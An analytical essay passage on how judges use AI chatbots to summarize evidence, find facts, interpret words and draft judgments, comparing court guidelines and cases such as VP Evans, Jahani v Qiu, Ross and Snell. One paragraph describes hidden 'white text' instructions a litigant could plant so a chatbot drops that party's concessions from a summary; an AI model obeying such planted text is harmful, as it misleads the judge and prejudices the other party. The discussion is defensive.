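A judge who uses a chatbot to summarize submissions or evidence needs to know whether the summary left out anything important, and courts differ on how to check this. Comparing the two texts side by side shows every change when a chatbot corrects a paragraph, but it is of little use with a summary, which has to leave out most of the original.

In its guidance of October 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summarizing large bodies of text first among the potentially useful tasks for AI, and asks judges to make sure that a summary is accurate. An earlier part of the guidance is stricter. It says, "Judges must always read the underlying documents," and that AI tools "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence." An English judge may therefore use an AI summary only in addition to reading the documents.

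The Supreme Court of Victoria permits AI summaries and chronologies of case materials on the condition that they are "not a substitute for reading and/or listening to evidence and submissions." The state's County Court has adopted the same position, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI*.

The guidelines of the Cour supérieure du Québec and the province's other courts also require a summary to be "strictly descriptive," with no assessment, interpretation or conclusion. For a chronology, the judge must first identify the events to include, and the software only arranges them.

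The Supreme Court of New South Wales bars judges from using AI for the "assessment or analysis of evidence" before they give reasons. Its guidelines have no clause on summaries and don't mention submissions, so using AI to summarize a witness statement may break the rule, while using it to summarize a lawyer's argument probably doesn't. Quebec's administrative labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, also refers specifically to evidence. Its judges do not use AI "to analyze the evidence in their stead," which seems to allow AI analysis alongside their own.

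There are reasons to be more lenient about AI summaries of submissions than about summaries of evidence. The parties choose which points to make in their submissions, and if there is a hearing, their lawyers can correct a judge who has misunderstood one. The meaning of evidence can depend on an exact phrase, or on a detail that seemed unimportant until another witness contradicted it. But overlooking an argument can be as unjust to a party as overlooking a document.

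### Reading the original and checking the summary

Judges in England and Victoria have to read the submissions and evidence. Quebec's guidelines instead tell judges to check the software's output against the source. A judge can check every statement in a summary this way without reading the rest of the original. This will expose false statements, but it will expose an omission only by chance, because the summary contains no statement about the missing material to check.

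Quebec's judges still have a general duty to consider the whole case, so they could not use the verification clause to justify skipping a submission. But the clause alone would not protect a party whose argument was missing from a summary. The New South Wales guidelines come closer to addressing this problem because they direct judges to verify AI research for "completeness" as well as accuracy. The English clause on summaries covers only accuracy. To check a summary for completeness, however, a judge has to know what the original contained, which means reading it.

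Reading the documents also gives judges some protection against manipulation. The English guidance warns of "white text," instructions that a litigant hides in a document, for instance in white letters on a white background, so that software detects them but people don't. A party could hide an instruction to leave its concessions out of any summary. A judge who reads the document won't see the instruction, but will see the concession and may notice that it is missing from the summary. Quebec's guidelines tell judges not to give a chatbot the parties' documents without first checking their content, origin and format.

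### Whether summarizing is already judging

Suppose the neighbor in the leaking roof case states that tiles came off during the storm, that it was getting dark, and that the neighbor had been quarreling with the homeowner about a fence. A chatbot summarizes this as "The neighbor saw tiles come off during the storm." The summary is true and helps the builder, but it omits two facts that make the neighbor look like a much weaker witness. Leaving them out is partly a decision about how far to believe the neighbor.

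The order and length of a summary's points also affect how a judge sees the case. If a summary of the whole case opens with the late inspection by the homeowner's expert and spends three sentences on it, the judge will probably think the delay is central. The argument that summarizing is already judging rests on these choices about what to select, where to put it and how much weight to give it, none of which requires a false statement.

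Judges have long worked from other people's summaries. Law clerks write memoranda on the file, and English barristers supply skeleton arguments, short written outlines of their case. Even in *Morgan*, the US Supreme Court let subordinates sift and analyze the evidence.

*The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes a South African case that goes further. Milo recalls assisting an arbitrator in 1999 and writing the first draft of the award. The losing company learned this from the arbitrator's bill and complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, since the parties had accepted that the assistant would do substantive work. It held that the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues." If a draft of the whole award can pass that test, so can a summary. But Milo had worked from the arbitrator's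 own views and instructions, and arbitration rests on the parties' consent in a way that litigation does not.

The reply that judges already rely on skeleton arguments and clerks' memoranda defeats the claim that only a judge may summarize, but it is less convincing about omissions. A skeleton argument is openly one-sided, and the other side files its own, so each party has a motive to supply what its opponent left out. A chatbot's summary looks neutral, and there is usually no opposing summary to compare it with. A clerk's memorandum is more comparable, since it is just as private and a tired clerk can also miss a point. But the judge can ask the clerk why something is missing and get an answer from someone who remembers reading the file.

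In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to Milo, the software summarizes the submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the software then drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and finalize. The parties have good reason to notice if a summary leaves out one of their arguments. Courts could also send summaries to the parties to check, though this would add a step to each case and some parties would argue about the wording.

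### Judge McNall's tax decision

The best-known judicial use of AI summaries is in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Christopher McNall, a part-time judge and a barrister specializing in tax and agricultural law, decided the case, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described it as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind.

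The case involved eleven appeals over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers had asked McNall to make HMRC, the UK tax authority, disclose more documents, partly to establish whether they had claimed relief under tax treaties in time. He did not have to decide how much tax anyone owed. Both sides agreed that he could decide the application without a hearing. He had five written submissions, dated between September 2024 and July 2025, and the documents enclosed with them.

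McNall granted the application in part. He ordered HMRC to search again for tax returns and official forms, and to disclose its correspondence on the disputed matters with the taxpayers, their advisers and their trustees. He refused to order disclosure of HMRC's internal documents or its exchanges with foreign tax authorities.

The judge added a postscript about AI. He had used Copilot Chat, which judges can access through the judiciary's secure platform, "principally" to summarize the documents, and had not used it for legal research. He treated the summaries "only as a first-draft" and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He wrote that the evaluation of the arguments and the terms of the order were entirely his own. He also cited a 2024 practice direction from the Senior President of Tribunals, which encourages tribunals to make full use of tools that help them produce decisions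 quickly.

McNall thought the application well suited to AI because it was a discrete question of case management. The parties had made their arguments entirely in writing, he had heard no evidence, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. These are good reasons, because a judge with everything on paper can compare the summaries with all of the material, which is impossible when part of the case depends on how a witness answered questions. Submissions and evidence were not entirely separate, however, since the enclosures included extracts from old correspondence that McNall relied on as "some evidence" on two issues in the appeals.

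He said that the summaries were accurate, but not how he had checked this or whether he had looked for omissions. He listed the five submissions as documents he had "considered," so he may well have read them all in full. The word "principally" implies that he also used the software for something else, which he did not describe.

The parties can do some checking themselves. The decision sets out the five categories of documents that the taxpayers wanted and HMRC's four grounds for opposing the request, so each side can see whether McNall had taken in its case. He referred to an earlier ruling that a decision must make clear that judges have "brought their own independent judgment to bear." A decision that sets out the arguments and answers them is fairly good evidence of that, even if software helped summarise them. McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, called the decision unremarkable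 apart from the postscript, and no appeal appears to have followed.

The dispute itself was about omissions. HMRC said it had disclosed 417 documents after going through nine boxes. McNall doubted the search partly because the taxpayers had eight documents for 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. Nobody could have discovered this by checking the entries.

### A missing fourth argument

Suppose the builder's lawyers in the roof case file a 14-page submission with five arguments:

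1. The builder fitted the waterproof layer.
2. The storm tore it off.
3. The homeowner's expert inspected the roof too late to say otherwise.
4. The contract bars any claim unless the homeowner reported the defect in writing within a year, and the homeowner only telephoned.
5. A repair would cost far less than the new roof the homeowner wants.

The fourth argument takes up two sentences on page nine, under the same heading as the third. The chatbot's summary begins, "The builder makes four main points," and presents the other arguments accurately and in good prose.

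The omission could decide the case. If the builder is right about the contract, the homeowner loses regardless of what happened to the waterproof layer. A judge who works from the summary might reject the four remaining arguments for sound reasons and order the builder to pay.

| What the judge does | Would it reveal a false statement in the summary? | Would it reveal the missing argument? |
|---|---|---|
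| Reads only the summary | Only if the statement is implausible | No |
| Looks up each statement in the submission | Yes | Only if the judge happens to notice it on page nine |
| Compares the summary with the submission's headings | Rarely | No, because it has no heading of its own |
| Asks the chatbot whether it left anything out | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Reads the homeowner's reply | If the reply covers the point | If the homeowner answered the argument |
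| Reads the whole submission | Yes, with reasonable care | Very probably |
| Sends the summary to both parties | Very probably | Very probably |

Looking up each statement is the most misleading of these checks, because it takes real work and every statement turns out to be correct. The judge becomes more confident in a summary that still omits the builder's best argument. Asking the chatbot what it left out is worth doing, because it takes almost no effort and may well produce that missing fourth argument. But if the chatbot answers that the summary is complete, the judge has learned little, since the same software gave that argument too little weight the first time.

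Even a judge who reads the full submission does better to read it before the summary. After seeing a summary that lists "four main points", the judge may mistake a fifth, made in two sentences on page nine, for a detail of the third. If the judge reads the submission first, with no number in mind, they will notice that the summary has only four.

The judge could also ask the chatbot for a table with one line for each numbered paragraph of the submission. This would be a poor introduction to the case, and a line could still misdescribe its paragraph, but omitted arguments would be much easier to spot because missing paragraphs would leave gaps in the numbering.

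### Counting errors

A single error rate for AI summaries can mislead, because a tool could rarely make false statements and still regularly omit important arguments. The two kinds of error also need different tests. Researchers can find false statements by comparing the summary with its source. To count omissions, they first need a list of what a good summary must contain, and two lawyers may draw up different lists.

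The judges' pilot at the Superior Court of Québec provides no figures for long documents because the court had set its agents to decline them. The English judiciary has run pilots on summarization, chronologies and document analysis. Rose reports that these pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed, but gives no error rates.

*Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes *Jahani v Qiu*, an Australian insolvency case in which the companies suing wanted to prove the contents of about 7,627 documents through summaries. Generative AI extracted the information, and the companies' lawyers reviewed and corrected the results. They served the summaries on 11 August 2026, and an updated version with the underlying documents three days later. The defendants spot-checked this material and found errors. The companies admitted the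 errors but disputed that they mattered.

The case shows that lawyers missed some mistakes in a manual review, but not how many. Spot checks are a poor way to find out. Suppose 2 percent of the summaries, or about 153, contained a serious error. A lawyer who checked 50 at random would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and on average would find one, leaving 152 undetected. If all 50 turned out to be correct, the true error rate could still be almost 6 percent, which is more than 400 documents. Spot checks can show that a set of summaries is unreliable, but a clean result does little to show that any particular summary is correct.

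### The time a summary saves

A judge who reads the whole submission can still save time by having a chatbot summarize it. Suppose the builder's submission takes 40 minutes to read and summarizing it for the judgment would take another 30. A chatbot produces the summary almost at once, and a judge who has just read the original might correct it in ten minutes, which reduces the total from 70 minutes to 50. A judge who skipped the submission and only checked the summary's statements against it might finish in 15 minutes, but would probably miss the fourth argument.

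The time judges can legitimately save is therefore mostly in writing, which fits McNall's description of his summaries as a first draft. They lose that saving in places such as New South Wales, where judges may not put a chatbot's text into a judgment. Summaries also help judges who have read the documents once and need to find a passage, or to refresh their memory when they write the judgment weeks after the hearing. The early adopters NCSC describes named efficiency as the main benefit of generative AI, though interviews are better evidence of what judges believe than of how much time they save.

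The duty to read everything is hardest to meet in the largest cases, where a summary would be most useful. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, thinks AI is valuable for summarizing large volumes of material in complex cases but would never let it replace judging. A judge can respect both parts of that view when a case has a few hundred pages, but when it has 7,627 documents, somebody has to decide which ones the judge won't read.

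Australian evidence law has a way to catch errors in summaries that doesn't depend on the judge reading everything. Both sides in *Jahani* agreed that summaries would help them avoid putting thousands of documents before the court. The summaries would become part of the record, and the opposing side would have the originals and a chance to correct mistakes. A summary that a judge obtains privately from a chatbot has neither safeguard, so the judge has to check it against the originals.

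The opposing party needs time to check the summaries. The defendants in *Jahani* complained that they could not do this and prepare for trial at the same time, and the court moved the start of the hearing from 28 September 2026 to 1 February 2027. It made the companies pay the costs wasted by the delay, mainly because they had disclosed the growing scale of the exercise so late. It did not criticize them for using AI on what it regarded as a mechanical task. Justice Cheeseman suggested that the defendants could speed up their own review with similar technology, as long as they verified the results against the source documents. If both sides use AI but verify only a sample of the results, most of the source documents may go unread.

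## Facts and law obtained from a chatbot

A chatbot that summarizes the parties' documents works from material the parties have seen. If a judge instead asks it a question without giving it any documents, the answer comes from outside the case. How much this matters depends on the question. In the leaking roof case, the judge might ask about the law, the ordinary meaning of a word in the contract, or a fact about the world.

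| The judge asks | Kind of question | May the judge usually look beyond what the parties supplied? | What the judge can check the answer against |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the homeowner have to sue? | Law | Yes | Statutes and earlier judgments |
| Would most people call a waterproof layer part of the "roof covering"? | Word meaning | Yes, at least in dictionaries | Dictionaries and examples of usage, which may disagree |
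| How many years does such a layer last? | Fact | No, with a narrow exception | Evidence from the parties |

The law is public and the same for everyone, and a judge has to apply it correctly even if both sides' lawyers have missed a statute. An appeal court can correct a mistake of law by reading the same sources. Mistakes of fact are much harder to correct on appeal, so the parties need a chance to challenge the evidence before the judge decides. The meaning of a word can involve both law and fact. Courts generally treat interpreting a statute or contract as a legal question, but a claim about what people ordinarily mean by a word is also a factual claim.

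### The rule against investigating

The American Bar Association publishes a Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most states have adapted for their own judges. Rule 2.9(C) forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own. They may consider only the evidence the parties present and facts that qualify for judicial notice. Taking judicial notice means accepting a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Under the federal rules of evidence, a fact qualifies if people in the court's area generally know it, or if the judge can readily establish it from a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. A party who asks in time has a right to be heard on whether the fact qualifies.

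In 2017 the association's ethics committee applied the rule to the internet in Formal Opinion 478. Judges should not go online for facts that bear on the outcome unless those facts qualify for judicial notice, and should not do their own research when they could easily ask the parties. They may not have their staff do this research for them. They may read up on an unfamiliar subject, provided they do not use that reading to settle a disputed fact.

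The opinion predates ChatGPT, but its reasoning also applies to chatbots. A chatbot's answer does not show that a fact is generally known, since a chatbot can also answer obscure questions. Nor is a chatbot a source whose accuracy is beyond question. If it correctly reports a temperature from an official weather record, the judge can take judicial notice of the record and does not need the chatbot.

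More recent guidance makes the connection explicit. Texas Bar Practice's *Guidelines for U.S. Judicial Officers Regarding the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* warn that judges who get information, analysis or advice from AI risk relying on "extrajudicial information and influences" that the parties could not address or rebut. They also mention the duty to avoid *ex parte* communication (contact with a judge about a case without the other side present). An August 2026 guide by five authors, four of them judges, builds on the Model Code. It classes using AI to research parties, witnesses or other facts outside the record as high-risk and inappropriate, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs*.

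All of this applies even if the chatbot is right. A judge who drove to the homeowner's house and measured the roof accurately would also break Rule 2.9(C), because the builder would have no chance to question the measurements.

### Solar panels in Gelderland

In June 2024, a judge of the Gelderland district court in the Netherlands had to estimate a homeowner's losses from solar panels shaded by the neighbors' roof extension. The owner said the panels had become 77 percent less profitable. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025) explains that the judge relied partly on ChatGPT for the average lifespan of solar panels, the average price of electricity, and whether damaged insulation could be reused. The judgment put the lifespan of panels from 2009 at 25 to 30 years, according to Practice Source's *Dutch Judge’s Use of ChatGPT Prompts Outrage, Disbelief in the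 Netherlands*.

The compensation depended on these details. Panels installed in 2009 would have ten years left from the date of the judgment if they last 25 years, and fifteen if they last 30. Choosing 30 years instead of 25 could therefore increase the owner's future loss by half.

The electricity price was an even worse question for ChatGPT, which could not search the internet at the time and could only reproduce prices from its training data. The owner's latest energy bill would have been better evidence. The judge did not state the ChatGPT version or the prompts, so nobody could repeat the queries. CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* describes the case as the first officially documented use of AI in a Dutch ruling, but a court spokesperson said judges might have used it before without mentioning it.

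Dutch civil judges have wide discretion to estimate damages, which is the best argument for what the judge did. Van Duin and Rietveld reply that this discretion mainly concerns uncertain matters and does not extend to establishing facts. That seems right for the price of electricity, which the parties could have proved. It is less clear for the panels' lifespan, because nobody could know in 2024 when those particular panels would fail. But even an estimate of the future needs some basis, and a manufacturer's warranty or an installer's evidence would have given the parties something to dispute.

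Van Duin and Rietveld also argue that a language model's output can never be a basis for fact-finding, because nobody can trace it to a verifiable source. This was a strong argument against the ChatGPT of early 2024. Chatbots now often link to web pages, although van Duin and Rietveld point out that the output still isn't an original source. A judge can meet that objection by opening the link and relying on the page itself, but that means investigating the facts online, which American judges may not do.

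### A dog in a hot car

The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025) contains a more careful experiment with ChatGPT. On a September afternoon when it reached 98°F, Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car with the windows open three to five inches. Firefighters had let the dog out by the time she returned, about an hour and twenty minutes later. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty.

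The appeals court reversed the conviction by two votes to one. The prosecution had not shown how hot it was inside the car, and an animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon "looked fine." The majority held that a judge may use common sense to draw inferences from evidence but not to replace missing evidence. The trial judge had taken judicial notice of a National Weather Service printout for the outdoor temperature, but no comparable source existed for the temperature in Ross's car.

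Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, thought the other evidence and common knowledge were enough. To test his view of common knowledge, he asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98 degrees with the windows down a few inches. It answered that this is "very harmful" and that the car could pass 120 degrees within minutes. His three law clerks ran the same query and got slightly different answers, all beginning with "Yes." He then asked about the facts of an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, and ChatGPT answered, in effect, that it depends.

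Deahl argued that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true, and much less likely if it is false. He did not claim that every fact ChatGPT can supply is common knowledge. For example, its answers to him had also included the fact that niobium is the forty-first element, which most people don't know.

The majority responded by asking ChatGPT to value a car like the one in an earlier case, where the court had ruled that prosecutors had not proved that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT put the value at $3,000 to $5,000, so a confident answer did not amount to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt," and ChatGPT replied that this depended on its condition, mileage and other factors, so both sides got answers that suited them by choosing what to ask.

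Deahl's original query also left out the shade of a nearby tree and the dog's lack of symptoms when it came out, the two facts that mattered most to the majority. He had reason to, since he thought the video showed very little shade and a dog panting heavily. But the reply could not help settle the disagreement, because the query assumed his side of it.

Judge John Howard, who joined the majority, praised both colleagues for using ChatGPT as an aid to thought, with "no delegation of decision-making." He was right that they had not delegated the decision, because both gave full reasons that did not depend on the chatbot. But their use of ChatGPT raises a separate problem under the rule on the record, which the majority applied more strictly to ordinary websites than to ChatGPT. It cited a Department of Energy page on how much trees cool the air, then declined to rely on it because testing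 at trial might have debunked it. Testing might also have debunked ChatGPT's figure of 120 degrees, which did not even have a named publisher.

This did little harm in a dissent, and Deahl called the passage "color commentary." It would have been much more serious if the trial judge had asked ChatGPT the same question before convicting Ross, because the answer would have supplied the fact that the prosecution had failed to prove.

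### Judge Newsom and the ordinary meaning of words

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand its words. They have long consulted dictionaries for this without telling the parties first. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a 2024 Eleventh Circuit appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom proposed that judges also consult chatbots. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, a child was injured, and his insurer refused to cover him. The parties disputed whether installing it was "landscaping" under his policy.

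The court decided the case on other grounds, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not install playground equipment. Newsom agreed with the result and wrote separately about how he had approached the word "landscaping." He had found the dictionaries inconclusive. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted his instinct, so he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer covered changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes," including paths and fences. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it could be, and Google's Bard answered that it was a matter of opinion.

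Newsom came to regard the second question as a mistake. A chatbot's best use, he thought, is to help show how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and not to apply the word to the facts of a case. He offered several arguments for that limited use:

- The models train on enormous amounts of everyday writing.
- They can distinguish senses by context, such as a baseball bat from the animal.
- They cost little, whereas judges have no time to survey the public.
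- A judge can publish the queries and answers, but rarely explains why one dictionary definition won out over another.

He also acknowledged that chatbots hallucinate, that people who write little online may be underrepresented, and that lawyers or judges could shop around for a favorable answer. When he asked about "toboggan," ChatGPT described only the sled, not the knitted cap that the word means in parts of the South. He recommended trying several prompts and models and reporting all the results, which he would treat only as "datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other tools.

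The usual dictionary method of looking up each word separately does not always work for phrases. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), also before the Eleventh Circuit, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentencing guidelines called for a harsher sentence if he had "physically restrained" the cashier. The court followed its precedents and held that he had. Newsom agreed that the precedents were binding but thought them wrong, and he asked ChatGPT and Claude what the phrase ordinarily means. Both described holding people or using devices such as handcuffs, which supported his view.

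Judge Kevin Newsom was worried when Claude worded its answer differently after he repeated his question. He then ran the query ten times on each of three chatbots, Techdirt reports. He concluded that the variation had a technical explanation and resembled the way people vary their own speech, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024).

### How stable the answers are

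Newsom's experiment measured how much the answers vary when the question stays the same. But judges and lawyers choose their own wording, and small changes in wording might affect the answers more. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a minor accident damages a GPS unit inside a car, and the question is whether the unit is a car "accessory" under the policy. An earlier study had put the scenarios to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States.

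The researchers gave each scenario to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, phrasing the final question in nine ways. One version ended with "yes or no?" and another with "no or yes?" Others asked whether the person was *not* covered, or swapped the order of two multiple-choice answers. These changes should not affect what "accessory" means, but they could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers matched the human ones moderately at best. The paper also cites Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five interpretive questions and also found that wording had a considerable effect.

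These objections to Newsom's final proposal are weaker than they first appear. The researchers asked models to apply a word to particular facts, which he had decided judges should not ask them to do. They also steered the models toward an immediate yes or no, whereas a judge would normally let a chatbot explain its answer. The models are well out of date, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Still, a definition is useful only if it helps someone decide whether the policy covers the trampoline or the GPS unit. If a judge will not trust a chatbot with that step, the chatbot's definition adds little to a dictionary's.

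A chatbot's definition may add less than Newsom thought. Purushothama and colleagues suggest that a chatbot asked for a definition probably draws more on what people have written about words, such as dictionary entries, than on how people use them. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land," and ChatGPT's answer began with "altering the visible features of an area of land." A judge who counted both as support for Snell might have been counting one source twice, though the similarity does not prove that ChatGPT was repeating Wikipedia.

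Polling a sample of people would be a better test of ordinary meaning, and Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench asking 100 ordinary speakers. A chatbot could be a cheap substitute if researchers first showed that the particular model predicts such polls well, including on the close questions that reach appeal courts. A better model could meet that standard where GPT-4 did not. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) examines whether courts may use language models to interpret insurance policies.

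### Legal research

Judges may research the law on their own, so the main objection to their asking a chatbot about it is that the answers may be unreliable. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises English judges against AI research they cannot verify, though it accepts that AI may help them find material they "would recognise as correct" but do not have to hand. It also warns that public chatbots' answers about the law are often based on American and historic sources.

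If the judge in the roof case remembers a leading decision on clauses that require written notice of a defect but has forgotten its name, the judge can easily confirm a chatbot's suggestion. A judge who has never dealt with such clauses can catch an invented citation by looking up the cases the chatbot names, but will not know whether it has left out a later decision that went the other way. The English advice therefore makes AI most useful to judges who already know the law and need it least, because omissions are hard for other judges to notice.

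The advice is harder to apply to AI built into a legal database. The English guidance distinguishes public chatbots, which do not answer from authoritative databases, from the "maintained authoritative legal sources" that judges should use for the final check. A legal database with a built-in chatbot fits partly in both categories. Van Duin and Rietveld describe a Dutch example, GenIA-L, which answers from a legal database and lists its sources. They warn that such a tool can still combine passages that do not belong together, or use an article that a change in the law has made obsolete.

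The Stanford study of hallucination in such tools also measured accuracy. Van Duin and Rietveld report that the legal tools gave accurate answers in 20 to 65 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 49 percent. At least one legal tool was therefore accurate less often than a general model, since an answer can contain no false statements and still fail to answer the question. These figures are as dated as the study's hallucination rates.

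An ordinary database search gives the judge a list of cases to read. An AI tool has already picked the cases and stated what they establish, so the judge reads them looking for confirmation. Judges are safer starting from the authorities in the parties' submissions and asking the software whether later decisions have changed them. The 2026 guide summarized by eDiscovery Today includes checking legal authorities among the promising uses of AI.

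The Model Code's rule on outside legal advice might also apply. It lets a judge get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert, but the judge must first tell the parties who will be consulted and on what subject, and must let them respond to the advice. The rule refers to a person, so it does not literally cover software. A chatbot that lists cases on written notice works like an index, which no judge has to disclose, but one that explains why the homeowner's telephone call was not enough is much closer to the expert. The Texas guidelines' mention of "analysis, or advice" as well as information suggests the same distinction.

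### Would telling the parties solve the problem?

After the Gelderland judgment, some Dutch commentators argued that a judge could use ChatGPT's figures if the parties had a chance to discuss them. One of them, Ernste, compared the chatbot to public sources such as newspapers and Google Maps. Van Duin and Rietveld disagree because, in their view, the judge would be asking the parties to comment on an arbitrary amount with no traceable basis.

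Giving notice would do more good than they acknowledge. If the judge had proposed a lifespan of 25 to 30 years, the panels' owner could have produced the manufacturer's warranty, and the neighbors could have produced evidence of earlier failures. The judge would then have decided on that evidence. If both sides had accepted 25 years, the judge could have used the figure because they agreed on it, wherever it came from. But asking the parties how long the panels would last could have achieved all this, and would have been better because a figure from the judge may anchor the discussion and a party without a lawyer may hesitate to contradict it.

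In a criminal trial, notice could make matters worse. Suppose the trial judge in *Ross* had announced that ChatGPT said the car would have reached 120 degrees, and had invited a response. Ross would have had to disprove a fact that the prosecution had never proved, even though the D.C. Court of Appeals stressed that a defendant does not have to prove anything. The judge would also have been helping the prosecution fill a gap in its case.

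When a judge uses a chatbot to help interpret a word, notifying the parties before the decision would work reasonably well. Judge Newsom published his prompts only in his opinion, when it was too late for the parties to comment. With earlier notice, Snell's lawyers could have quoted ChatGPT's answer on whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, and the insurer could have replied with Bard's. Each side would probably have looked for the wording that suited it best. The exchange might not have settled what "landscaping" means, but it would have shown the judge how much the answers depended on the wording of the question.

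If a judge uses a chatbot to find an important case that neither side has cited, the judge can send the case to the parties and ask for submissions on it. Their lawyers have good reason to look for a later decision that the chatbot missed. They can read the case themselves, so they don't need the chatbot's answer.

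## Drafting judgments, from routine text to reasons

After settling the facts and the law in the leaking roof case, the judge still has to write the judgment. A chatbot can draft any part of it in seconds, including the explanation of why the homeowner won. Courts treat the parts very differently, and they disagree most about whether a judge who has decided the case alone may then ask a chatbot for a first draft of the reasons.

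### Part by part

American judges are already trying AI on the routine parts of this work. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) mentions jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

The table contrasts permissive rules with stricter ones and adds two Latin American sources to the documents compared earlier. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), Colombia's judicial council, published a guide to what the country's Constitutional Court allows. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) bind judges in the Argentine province of Chubut.

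| Part of the work | A more permissive rule | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard directions | South Carolina: AI may draft orders under direct human oversight | Quebec: only some administrative tasks |
| Procedural history | Quebec: yes, if the judge checks and adopts the text | New South Wales: no |
| Statement of the law | Colombia: AI may help find and trace case law | Quebec: AI may not be a source of legal authority |
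| Findings of fact | England: AI may assist but not displace the judge's assessment | Quebec, New South Wales and Colombia: no |
| Reasons | Chubut: AI may produce drafts | Quebec, New South Wales and Colombia: no |
| Order | South Carolina: AI may draft the wording, with oversight | Everywhere: AI may not choose the outcome |

Directions are orders that prepare a case for trial, for instance by fixing a date for expert reports. Their wording hardly varies, but the judge has discretion over the dates. If a chatbot proposes three weeks for expert evidence and the judge keeps that deadline, a party may not have time to find an expert.

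A procedural history is probably the safest part to generate, because the judge can check every date against the court's file. Generating a statement of the law is riskier. A chatbot may word the burden of proof differently each time, and a change from "more likely than not" to "clearly shown" would hold the homeowner to the wrong standard. Judges already reuse the same paragraph on the burden of proof for years, and because they have checked it, using it as a template is safer and just as quick. Quebec's guidelines are stricter and, according to CFJC Today, rule out AI as a source of legal reasoning as well as of authority.

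Few rules deal separately with how the order is worded once the judge has chosen the outcome. The order is usually short, and the losing side must obey it exactly, so a judge gains little by having software write it.

### Whether writing the reasons tests the decision

Quebec's Court of Appeal observed in 2008 that decision-makers often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to give reasons for it. In *Baker*, a 1999 immigration case, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that writing reasons can produce a better decision because the writer has to set out the issues and the reasoning clearly. The Superior Court of Quebec relied on both passages in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), when it annulled an award that an arbitrator had apparently written with AI.

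Suppose the judge in the roof case has decided for the homeowner, mainly because the homeowner's expert found no trace of a waterproof layer. To write the reasons, the judge has to explain why this shows that the builder left the layer out. But the expert inspected the roof more than a year after the storm, and would also have found nothing if the storm had torn the layer off. The judge may then realize that the evidence supports neither side, and change the decision.

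A chatbot asked to draft reasons for finding against the builder might point out this gap. It might also write that the complete absence of the layer "strongly suggests" that the builder never fitted it, and a busy judge could accept that sentence because it reads smoothly.

Defenders of AI drafts can reply that editing tests a decision too. It is often easier to doubt someone else's sentence than one's own, and a judge who has spent a day writing a paragraph may be reluctant to discard it. Judges who work from law clerks' drafts already depend on this kind of test. A judge could also ask the software for the best arguments for the opposite decision, which few judges would take the time to write themselves.

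Editing can work, but it is a less reliable test than writing. A judge who edits the paragraph about the missing layer can approve the link between the evidence and the conclusion without noticing how weak it is, whereas a judge who writes the paragraph has to supply that link. It would help if, before asking for a draft, the judge wrote one sentence on each disputed point stating which evidence settles it and why. Chubut's directives appear to allow this, but the guidelines in Quebec and New South Wales don't.

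None of this shows that a judge who has a chatbot do the writing has also let it decide the case. Many judges announce the result at the end of a hearing and write their reasons later. Courts accept this, even though by then writing the reasons can't easily change the result.

### Judgments copied from one side

Long before chatbots, appeal courts had to deal with judges who signed text that others had written, usually the winning side's lawyers.

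In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a woman sued a city that had chosen a man over her as its recreation director. The trial judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won, asked her lawyer to draft full findings, and let the city object to them. The US Supreme Court criticized judges who adopt a winner's findings word for word, but held that such findings are still the court's own and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. It saw no reason to doubt that these findings were the judge's considered conclusions, since he had supplied the framework and the final version differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

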